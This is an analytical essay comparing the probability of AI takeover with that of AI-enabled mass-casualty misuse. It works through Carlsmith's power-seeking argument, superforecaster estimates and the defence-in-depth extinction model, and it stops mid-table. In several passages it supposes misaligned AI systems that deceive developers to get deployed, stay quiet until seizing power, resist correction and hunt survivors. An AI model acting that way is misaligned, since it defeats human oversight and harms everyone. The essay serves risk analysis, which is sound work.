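# Comparing AI takeover with mass-casualty misuse when the outcomes differ

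## Two causal chains and the outcomes they end in

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) commonly separate two dangers. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Misuse happens when a person or group deliberately uses AI to do harm or to seize power, and the usual example is a terrorist group that makes a pathogen with an AI system's help. People who set priorities for research, law or company policy want to know which danger is greater, and a natural way to answer is to compare their probabilities. But these are often probabilities of different outcomes, with takeover judged by the chance that humanity loses control for good and misuse by the chance that many people die. The ranking can change when both probabilities are for the same outcome.

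### The steps in each chain

The argument for takeover goes roughly as follows. Developers build AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, and companies and governments deploy them widely. Some agents pursue goals that nobody intended, and they gather resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. People notice too late or cannot stop them, and humanity loses control over the future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) draws on a longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to condense this into three premises: there are strong incentives to build powerful agents, perfectly controlled agents are harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and some imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over humans.

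The misuse chain starts with human intent. A group wants to kill large numbers of people but lacks the skill, so it obtains an AI model that supplies it. The group then gets past any controls on materials, makes a weapon and releases it. Defences against the weapon fail, and people die.

Each argument is a chain, and each step in it is a link. The endpoint is the outcome at which somebody stops the chain and reads off a probability. For a chain with three links A, B and C, the probability of reaching the end is

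P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule holds whether or not the links influence one another, as long as each factor is the probability of a link given that the earlier links have occurred. Errors arise when someone uses a figure estimated under different conditions. For instance, the share of ordinary outbreaks that health authorities contain is a poor guide to their chance of containing an attack in which the attacker chose the pathogen and release sites to defeat containment.

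Since no factor can exceed one, adding a link can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. A chain that ends at an early outcome therefore has an advantage over one that must continue to a late outcome. This advantage depends on how far the chain extends and has little to do with the number of links, because one can divide the same events into two steps or ten.

The chains can also merge. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built on a public AI model in 2023 and instructed to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but a person who released a more capable agent with the same instruction would start a misuse chain that ended in a takeover. Anyone comparing the two dangers has to assign such cases to one side or count them twice.

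### What the endpoints mean

A mass-casualty event kills many people, with a threshold that ranges from dozens to millions depending on who sets it. Definitions of "global catastrophe" also vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population (now more than 800 million people). An attack that killed 20 million people would meet only the first definition.

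The worst outcomes are called existential catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later specified that this means the potential for *desirable* development. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both definitions alongside a shorter one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says such a catastrophe can take three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia.

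Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which arguably includes an AI system built on Earth. Under this wording, if AI systems killed every human and carried on by themselves, judging the outcome would still require asking whether what they did next was valuable. Most people would probably object to that outcome whatever the answer.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stay closer to the biological species and distinguish three endpoints:

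- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that kills billions and leaves survivors does not reach this endpoint, and neither, yet, does one that leaves survivors unable to reproduce.
- Irreversible collapse: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. They need not be able to rebuild today's institutions for a collapse to count as reversible.
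- Permanent disempowerment: humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, along with every realistic means of regaining it. People may be numerous and prosperous all the while.

The last of these overlaps with Ord's dystopia but is not the same. Ord means a world locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. A future in which humanity lives comfortably under permanent AI rule would count as Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint but might not count as Ord's. They accept that calling such a future existential requires a normative judgment about which kinds of influence matter.

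Permanence is the hardest part of all these definitions to establish. Bostrom expects that civilization would eventually be rebuilt even after a complete global collapse, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, since the estimate only describes our uncertainty before the outcome is known. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers definitions based instead on how much expected future value an event destroys. Under such a definition, a war that left the survivors with a one-in-ten chance of recovery might already count as an existential catastrophe, and the causal chain would end one step sooner.

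Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula linking a catastrophe to these endpoints. If p is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened, then the chance of a permanent outcome through the catastrophe is p × (1 − Q). To this they add the chance of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, as when people gradually hand their decisions to AI systems and cannot take them back. They give no numbers for these terms. The factor 1 − Q is a continuation probability, meaning the chance that an event which has reached one endpoint goes on to a worse one.

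### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are fictitious. Over some fixed period, misuse has a 10% chance of killing a million people. An event of that size has a 20% chance of growing into a global catastrophe, defined here as the death of a tenth of humanity. A catastrophe of that size has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, through extinction or a collapse without recovery. The chance that misuse leads to a permanent catastrophe in this way is therefore 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. AI takeover, meaning permanent disempowerment, has a 5% chance over the same period, and half of all takeovers kill at least a million people.

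| Where the chains stop | Misuse | Takeover | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse at a million deaths, takeover at permanent loss of control | 10% | 5% | Misuse |
| Both at a permanent outcome | 0.1% | 5% | Takeover |
| Both at a million deaths | 10% | at least 2.5% | Misuse, unless failed takeovers kill very often |

The top row is the mismatched comparison. In the other two rows, both chains have the same endpoint and cover the same period. Takeover is fifty times as likely as misuse to cause permanent loss, but misuse is up to four times as likely to cause a million deaths. The takeover figure in the bottom row is a minimum because it leaves out failed takeover attempts, which can also kill a great many people. Those attempts would have to add another 7.5 percentage points for takeover to match misuse. Misuse also ranks first in the top row, but a reader who used that row to judge which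 danger is greater for humanity's long-term future would get the order backwards.

Misuse would match takeover at the permanent endpoint, and the reversal would disappear, if half of all million-death attacks ended in permanent loss. The example assumes one in a hundred. Misuse could also match takeover through a route that the 0.1% leaves out, since that figure covers only permanent loss through mass death. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss governments or small groups that use AI for surveillance and suppression and so lock in their rule, perhaps for good. This kind of misuse might cause few deaths. It belongs to the second term in Sienicki and Sienicki's sum, and in the invented example a 5% chance of it would be enough to put misuse level with takeover.

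### Three ways to repair the comparison

One remedy is to extend the misuse chain until it reaches a permanent outcome. This answers the question that people worried about takeover usually have in mind, but it requires knowing how likely mass casualties are to lead to such an outcome, which nobody has been able to observe. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that human extinction would take events that were either very improbable in the past or are unprecedented.

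Another option is to end the takeover chain earlier, at the deaths it causes. This endpoint is more concrete, but a temporary takeover that kills a million people then gets the same score as a permanent one that kills as many.

Another way to compare the chains is to leave them at different endpoints and weight each endpoint by how bad it is. Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk with three variables: how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, and how probable it is. Probabilities alone leave out the first two. In the invented example, let a million deaths count as 1, a global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity as 800, and a permanent outcome as an unknown W. Misuse has an 8% chance of stopping at a million deaths, a 1.9% chance of stopping at a global catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of reaching a permanent outcome, so it scores 0.08 + 15.2 + 0.001W. Takeover scores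 0.05W, even without counting the people it kills. Takeover is then the worse danger if W is above about 312, the equivalent of 312 million deaths.

Opinions about W differ enormously. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second destroys all the generations that would have followed. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length could still be lived. That count makes W about ten billion. With a weight that large, everything else in the sum is negligible and takeover again leads by fifty to one,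 as in the comparison at the permanent endpoint.

That result depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live. Someone who gives less weight to people who do not yet exist will choose a far smaller W. The 10<sup>16</sup> figure measures what extinction would destroy. A future in which people live well but have no say loses some part of that value, and which part is much less clear.

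### Why continuation probabilities vary

The 20% and the 5% in the example are each an average over very different events, so neither can be reused as a constant. Suppose that four in five million-death attacks use weapons that do not spread by themselves, and that these attacks have a 5% chance of leading to a global catastrophe, perhaps by starting a war. The remaining fifth use contagious pathogens and have an 80% chance. The average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 20%, as before. If AI makes pathogens easier to build, so that they account for half of such attacks, the average rises to 42.5%, although neither kind of attack has become more likely to escalate.

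Larger catastrophes are more likely to be existential. Bostrom argued in 2002 that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have been existential, whereas a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, could not, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Ord's judgment that an asteroid ten kilometres across would carry a high risk of extinction, though humanity might survive it, and that the risk is lower but not negligible for asteroids between one and ten kilometres across.

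But a catastrophe that is likely to continue past one endpoint may still be unlikely to reach the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly through smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Reisner and colleagues expect much less smoke. If Xia and colleagues are right, Bostrom's "smaller" war would kill about a quarter of humanity, well past any threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to reach virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It also has to develop faster than we can learn about it and respond.

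The kind of event matters even when the death toll is the same. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that one catastrophe may leave knowledge and coordination intact while another with similar losses may remove them permanently. The cause may also still be active. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast AI systems that have their own goals with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which are hard to clean up but do not resist cleanup. If a pathogen killed a million people, the survivors would usually face the pathogen and perhaps a small group of attackers, whereas after an attempted takeover with the same toll they would face an opponent that can adapt to whatever they try next. An equal death toll is therefore not a good reason to give both events the same continuation probability.

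### Published accounts that stop at different places

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six AI risks from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is "mass injury and loss of lives". In the pathway for sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is the AI creating bioweapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction. A third pathway, for gradual loss of control, ends with humans losing their autonomy.

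Biological weapons appear in both of the first two models, but they lead to mass death when humans use them and to extinction when the AI system does. This difference may be justified, since a superintelligent system could design a worse pathogen and use the drones against survivors. But these reasons concern only particular links in the causal chain. The extinction pathway comes from a work of fiction, and Chin concedes that arguments for sudden loss of control seldom spell out the physical steps.

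Chin does not, however, rank the models. The paper assigns neither probabilities nor severities, and each pathway represents one scenario among many. A mismatched ranking would arise only if a reader attached a probability to each model and ranked the results.

Hendrycks and colleagues also end their two chains at different outcomes. They illustrate misuse with a story in which an extremist group uses a leaked bioengineering model to design a virus with a long incubation period. The story ends after millions have died, with the virus contained later, if it ever is. Their argument about AI systems that seek power ends at human disempowerment. Elsewhere in the paper they call engineered pandemics a possible existential threat and an unshakable AI-backed totalitarian regime an existential risk, so they clearly think misuse can lead to worse outcomes than the one in their story. They give no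 probability for either chain. To compare the two, one would have to work out either what happens after the virus kills its first few million people or how many people the power-seeking systems kill while taking control.

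## Carlsmith's takeover argument, stopped at different steps

The longer argument that Hendrycks and colleagues condensed does include probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each one a credence, meaning a subjective probability. Each credence after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that all the premises are true, and stopping sooner gives the probability of an earlier outcome.

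### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out using a model of the world, and the model is accurate enough to show what the system would gain from having power over people. The premises, with his credences, are:

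1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars (65%).
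5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The first credence is based on Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He does not defend this forecast in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. The second credence is based on his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will help with many tasks people want done. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems will do those tasks instead.

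Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40% because developers need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one, and they can limit what it can do and monitor it. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. It might do this by deceiving its developers, but Carlsmith is unsure how common such deception would be, especially with people on the lookout for it. Developers might also deploy a doubtful system because they overrate their control of it or fear falling behind a competitor.

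On premise 4, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and he thinks companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He still puts the premise at 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, dangerous systems are tempting to deploy and some developers will be less careful than others. He is also pessimistic about international coordination.

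### Stopping at a trillion dollars of damage

Multiplying the first four credences (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65) gives a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose objectives differ from what people intended, seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Premise 5 lowers the figure to 5.4%, the chance of permanent disempowerment. Premise 6 lowers it to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5% for his overall estimate.

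The 13.5% is the best starting point for comparing takeover with an attack that kills many people, because premise 4 is the closest thing in this chain to a mass-casualty event. The gap between 13.5% and 5.4% implies about an 8% chance that AI systems seek power and do enormous damage without permanently disempowering humanity. The invented example in the previous section left out these failed takeovers, which are more likely than successful ones on Carlsmith's credences.

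Suppose the 10% chance of misuse killing a million people in that fictitious example also covers the period to 2070. Misuse then looks about twice as likely as takeover when compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%, but less likely when compared with his 13.5%, even though both of his figures reflect the same beliefs.

The second comparison is better than the first, but it's still rough, because premise 4 measures damage in dollars and the misuse figure measures it in deaths. For scale, Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. The $1 trillion threshold is therefore about six times the cost of Katrina, and it can be reached over any number of incidents. AI systems could pass it while killing few people, for example by stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, which are both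 among Carlsmith's examples of escalating failures. They could also kill many people and stay below it, depending on how deaths are valued. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths alone would come to $1 trillion, but an estimate that included only damaged property and lost output might be far lower for the same event.

For takeover to match the fictitious 10%, about three quarters of the trillion-dollar failures would have to kill at least a million people. This calculation excludes deadly failures that cost less than a trillion dollars, for which Carlsmith's premises give no estimate.

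In the misuse chain, attackers who kill everyone must first have killed a million people, so the chance of a million deaths cannot be lower than the chance of extinction. But AI could disempower humanity without mass death. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, for instance by supplying goods and services that people want. The chance that AI power-seeking kills a million people might therefore be below 5.1%, even though the chance of trillion-dollar damage is well above it.

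### What premise 5 adds

A terrorist attack that kills a million people reaches the mass-casualty endpoint even if the police arrest everyone responsible the next day. Premise 5, by contrast, requires that the harm keep growing while people try to stop it and that they lose control permanently. If they regain control, the premise is not met.

Carlsmith thinks that even if AI systems steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, humans might well contain each failure and then change the conditions that allowed it. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass new laws, and a frightening enough incident might lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. He points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that countries have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons.

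He also describes several ways in which correction could fail:

- AI capabilities might advance so quickly, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research, that people have little time to learn from early failures.
- Safer methods might cost more or produce weaker systems. Without strong coordination, the people who use them would then be at a disadvantage against people who don't.
- Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk. If other systems then disrupted civilization badly enough, the quiet ones might decide that the time had come.

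In a middle case, humans cannot remove the misaligned systems and end up sharing power with them. Premise 5 would not yet be true, but Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to increase their power.

The 40% for premise 5 depends heavily on what has happened in the earlier steps. A trillion-dollar disaster would give governments a much stronger reason to act, but it would also show that they had responded inadequately to earlier, smaller failures. Carlsmith allows for both. He stresses the very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of everyone, but says that if the first four premises have come true, "things are looking dire".

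Carlsmith's more general reason for worry is a contrast with nuclear contamination, which Hendrycks and colleagues also draw. Contamination may spread, but "it isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". Power-seeking AI systems might copy themselves, coordinate better than human groups and be immune to biological weapons, and their opponents might find nothing to retaliate against. Humans would also have advantages, such as infrastructure built for human use.

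AI power-seeking probably has a higher continuation probability than a pathogen attack that does equal damage, because a pathogen cannot plan its way around a quarantine. This difference doesn't establish how much higher the probability is, and it matters less if the AI systems are no more capable than the people opposing them.

Direct evidence on premise 5 is harder to find than evidence for the earlier premises. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divides the argument into similar steps and lists permanent disempowerment separately from existential catastrophe. Her review concentrates on whether AI systems develop unintended goals and seek power, and she judged the evidence on both "concerning but inconclusive". Even conclusive evidence on both questions would not show whether people could regain control afterwards.

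### Caveats and revisions

Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen without every premise being true. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that did not meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. For the same reason, the 13.5% from stopping early is a little low as an estimate of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned power-seeking. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

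The figure is a lower bound only for someone who accepts Carlsmith's credences, and he is not confident in them. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The number of steps may distort the answer. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the product. It is also hard to imagine properly what one would believe if all the earlier premises had come true. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He warns that this is a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The shorter version also has no separate step for a trillion dollars of damage, so nobody could use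 it to stop the argument at that point.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raises a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks that dividing the risk this way may bias estimates downward, because it directs attention to avoiding a catastrophe when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which may require getting many things right. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answers this kind of criticism by saying that an undivided claim can hide how many things must happen for it to be true. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but they affect the two stopping points unequally.

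If every credence is somewhat too low, the product of all six (5.1%) is too low by a larger factor than the product of the first four (13.5%), so the true ratio between them is smaller.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate of existential catastrophe had risen above 10%. The note gives no new credences for the premises, so the early-stop probability could have changed a lot or not at all. If he raised only premise 5, from 40% to 80%, the final probability would be 10.3% and the early-stop probability would still be 13.5%. If he instead kept premises 5 and 6 the same and raised his credences in the earlier ones, the early-stop probability would now be above 26%.

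His newest published figure dates from November 2025, when he moved to the AI company Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that technology built by such companies destroys "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. This is compatible with his 2022 figure, but it has no 2070 deadline and covers more than power-seeking AI, so the two should not be treated as one series.

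Readers who have changed their minds about premise 1 since 2021 can adjust both figures. If APS systems were certain to become feasible and the other credences stayed the same, the figure at the early stop would rise to 20.8% and the final figure to 7.9%, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Faster progress might also affect the later premises, for instance by leaving less time for correction.

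### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where Carlsmith then worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review his report. The superforecasters made forecasts separately, discussed them as a team, and updated them a final time in May 2023. The table shows their median forecast for each premise next to Carlsmith's original credence.

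| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
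| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

After premise 4, Carlsmith's estimate of 13.5% is close to the superforecasters' 10.4%. By the end, their estimates differ by a factor of about 25. Almost all of that difference comes from the last two premises. Given the first four, Carlsmith puts the probability that both hold at 38%, and the superforecasters put it at 2%. Premise 5 accounts for a factor of eight. Premise 6 accounts for a factor of a little more than two, largely because they disagree about what would make a future bad.

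The 0.2% in the table is the product of the superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises. When they estimated the chance that all six are true, their median was 1%. Multiplying medians does not generally give the median of everyone's products, since different people may be in the middle on different premises. The final figure is about a tenth of the figure at the early stop if we use the 1%, and about a fiftieth if we use the product. Either way, the superforecasters' estimates put the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster at only about one in ten, and they imply that humanity would very probably avoid permanent disempowerment even if one happened.

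On a separate question, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. This is higher than the 1%, but this question covers 130 more years and does not require Carlsmith's premises, so the two answers need not conflict.

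Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their record on such long-range questions.

Earlier reviewers of the report disagreed even more widely about the end of the chain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave premises 5 and 6 credences of 95% and 98%. His figures imply 47% at the early stop and 44% at the end, so stopping early changes his estimate little. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the same two premises 0.5% and 98%, which implies that about 0.5% of trillion-dollar failures would end in an existential catastrophe.

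## An engineered pandemic followed from release to extinction

The argument about misuse usually stops at mass death, which is roughly the stage Carlsmith's argument reaches at premise 4. Comparing it with his 5.1% estimate requires following the attack until nobody is left or the survivors can no longer recover. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a three-link model that applies to any cause of extinction, so it covers both a terrorist pandemic and a hostile AI system.

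### Prevention, response and resilience

In this model a danger has to get through three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, which here means severe enough that it might threaten the future of civilization. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species. People live all over the planet, some of them go months without outside contact or have years of stored food, and a surviving few might rebuild. The probability that a particular danger causes extinction by some date is

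p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Both g and e are continuation probabilities.

Most claims about AI and biological weapons are about c. If AI doubles the number of people able to carry out an attack, and c doubles with it, the chances of a global catastrophe and of extinction both double. The ratio between them, e, doesn't change. So evidence that AI helps attackers can make misuse look much worse at both endpoints without showing how much less likely extinction is than catastrophe.

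Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula mainly to decide how to spend money. Halving any of the three factors halves p, so they ask which factor a given sum can halve the most times. A factor close to one is usually a poor choice. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production rather than on keeping the damage local.

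Their endpoint includes slow routes to extinction. Civilization might collapse, fail to recover, and lose its last people centuries later to a disaster that a more advanced society would have survived. They leave open how likely recovery is. But the endpoint excludes permanent disempowerment, so a takeover that left people alive and safe would contribute nothing to p. The formula therefore gives a matched comparison only for extinction.

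The model also leaves out interactions between dangers. A global catastrophe that people survive may still weaken all three layers, and a second one soon afterwards might then kill everyone, even though neither could have done so alone.

### The classes at each stage

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort dangers separately at each layer, according to how they get through it.

The classification at the prevention layer depends on who starts the process and what those people know. Nobody starts a natural risk, such as an asteroid impact. When a small group is responsible, the risk is *unseen* if the group does not know about the harm, an *accident* if it foresaw the harm but did not intend it, and *malicious* if it intended the harm. The corresponding classes for large populations are *latent* risks, *commons* risks and *conflict*. Asbestos was a latent risk on a smaller scale, because people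 used it widely before they knew it harmed their health. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but continue because nobody coordinates a halt.

At the response layer, risks differ in how their damage grows. A *large* risk is already global when people can first react. A *leverage* risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a handful of people with access to a chain of command start a nuclear war. A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, as epidemics do.

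The classes for the last layer describe how a catastrophe reaches everyone. A *ubiquity* risk is present everywhere people could live, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere. A *vector* risk reaches the places where people are because people carry it there. In an *agency* risk, someone deliberately tries to reach everyone. Two other classes work indirectly. A *habitat* risk ruins the environment people depend on, and a *capability* risk removes something society needs for long-term survival.

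The paper applies the scheme to five examples:

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| Asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| False alarm starts a nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| Proxy war escalates to nuclear war and irreversible collapse | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
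| AI agent kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The terrorist pandemic and the AI agent differ in every column, although both end in extinction. Some of these labels are debatable. In 2020 the AI example counted as "unseen" because nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave that way. AI companies now warn publicly about this danger, so "accident" is arguably the better label. The leverage label depends on one algorithmic improvement setting off the AI's growth in power, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the process might instead be a fast cascade.

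The scaling column affects g. A cascade gives people many chances to respond, and because an epidemic grows exponentially, an early response is far more effective than a late one. A leverage risk allows few chances, though blocking a single step may be enough to stop it. This difference seems to favour humanity in the pandemic case, but the paper notes that the response can fail if people don't notice the cascade, if they can't cooperate, or if it moves too fast.

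### Why an agent changes the last link

To kill everyone directly, a disease that people carry has to get to the people who are hardest to reach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a list that includes people in disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. A disease that killed 98% of the world's population of about 8 billion would leave 160 million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider a catastrophe that kills 99.9999%, which would leave 8,000, a population that might or might not recover. Reaching that level would mean cutting the 160 million survivors by a further factor of 20,000, and the remaining survivors are likely to be the most isolated or the most resistant.

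Unlike a disease, an agent can look for survivors, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think its ability to anticipate plans for survival may make the resilience layer easier to get through.

Suppose, for illustration, that twenty isolated communities remain, any one of which could carry on the species. If a disease has a 90% chance of reaching each community, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches all twenty is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If a hostile agent has only a 50% chance of finding any given community in a year but can search for ten years, the chance that it finds all twenty is about 98%.

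Both figures depend on assumptions that could be wrong. The communities may not be independent. If they all receive supplies from the same few ports, a disease that reaches one will probably reach others, and 12% is too low. The agent has to keep working for ten years after a catastrophe that may have destroyed the power stations and factories it relies on. It also has to have the goal of finding every survivor, whereas an AI system that kills people to prevent interference could stop once the survivors were too weak to interfere.

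The distinction between vector and agency risk also does not fully match the one between misuse and takeover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count both human and machine actors under agency risk. Terrorists who used AI-controlled weapons to hunt survivors would add an agency risk to a vector risk, as would the AI system that uses both bioweapons and drones in Chin's pathway. The value of e is higher for any attacker, human or AI, that can keep searching for survivors.

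### Three estimates for biological weapons

The formula comes with no values for c, g or e. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, had already tried to estimate the chance of human extinction from biological weapons. They first give reasons to doubt that a disease could kill everyone. It would have to spread to remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. Natural selection may also work against the deadliest strains, since more lethal diseases often spread less well.

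On the other side, they point to a species of rat on Christmas Island that disease drove extinct, and to Native American peoples who met European diseases without immunity. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%. These cases show that disease can destroy nearly all of a population, especially when several diseases arrive together. They are weaker evidence about the step from near-total loss to human extinction. If a disease infected 95% of the world's present population and killed 98% of those it infected, about 550 million people would survive.

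Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the probability in three ways. The quickest uses a 2008 survey of conference participants, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The paper's cost table lists a range of 0.05% to 2%, but 0.05% was the participants' answer for natural pandemics, so this approach gives only the 2% figure for engineered ones.

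Another estimate concerns research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie begin with an annual chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in the United States causes a global pandemic, a figure from a risk assessment by the company Gryphon Scientific. They double this because the assessment rated deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, then multiply by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research happens in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a permanent collapse. The resulting risk is between 1.6 × 10<sup>-8</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> a year. Half of this comes from accidents, so the estimate for misuse alone is half as large.

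The remaining approach extrapolates from past casualties using a power law, a rule under which events become rarer by the same factor each time their size increases tenfold. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is taken as

P(deaths ≥ x) = x<sup>-0.5</sup>.

Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes an attack about three times rarer. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives a probability of 0.000014 per attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on this scale eventually end in extinction, for instance because society breaks down. This gives an extinction probability of 1.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> a year.

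They do the same for war with an exponent of 0.41, which puts about one war in 10,000 above 5 billion deaths. They assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible in a tenth of these extreme cases, and again that one in ten of those leads to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> a year.

| Estimate | Starting event and its chance per year | Assumed step to the final outcome | Chance of the final outcome per century |
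|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | None given | None given | 2% by 2100 |
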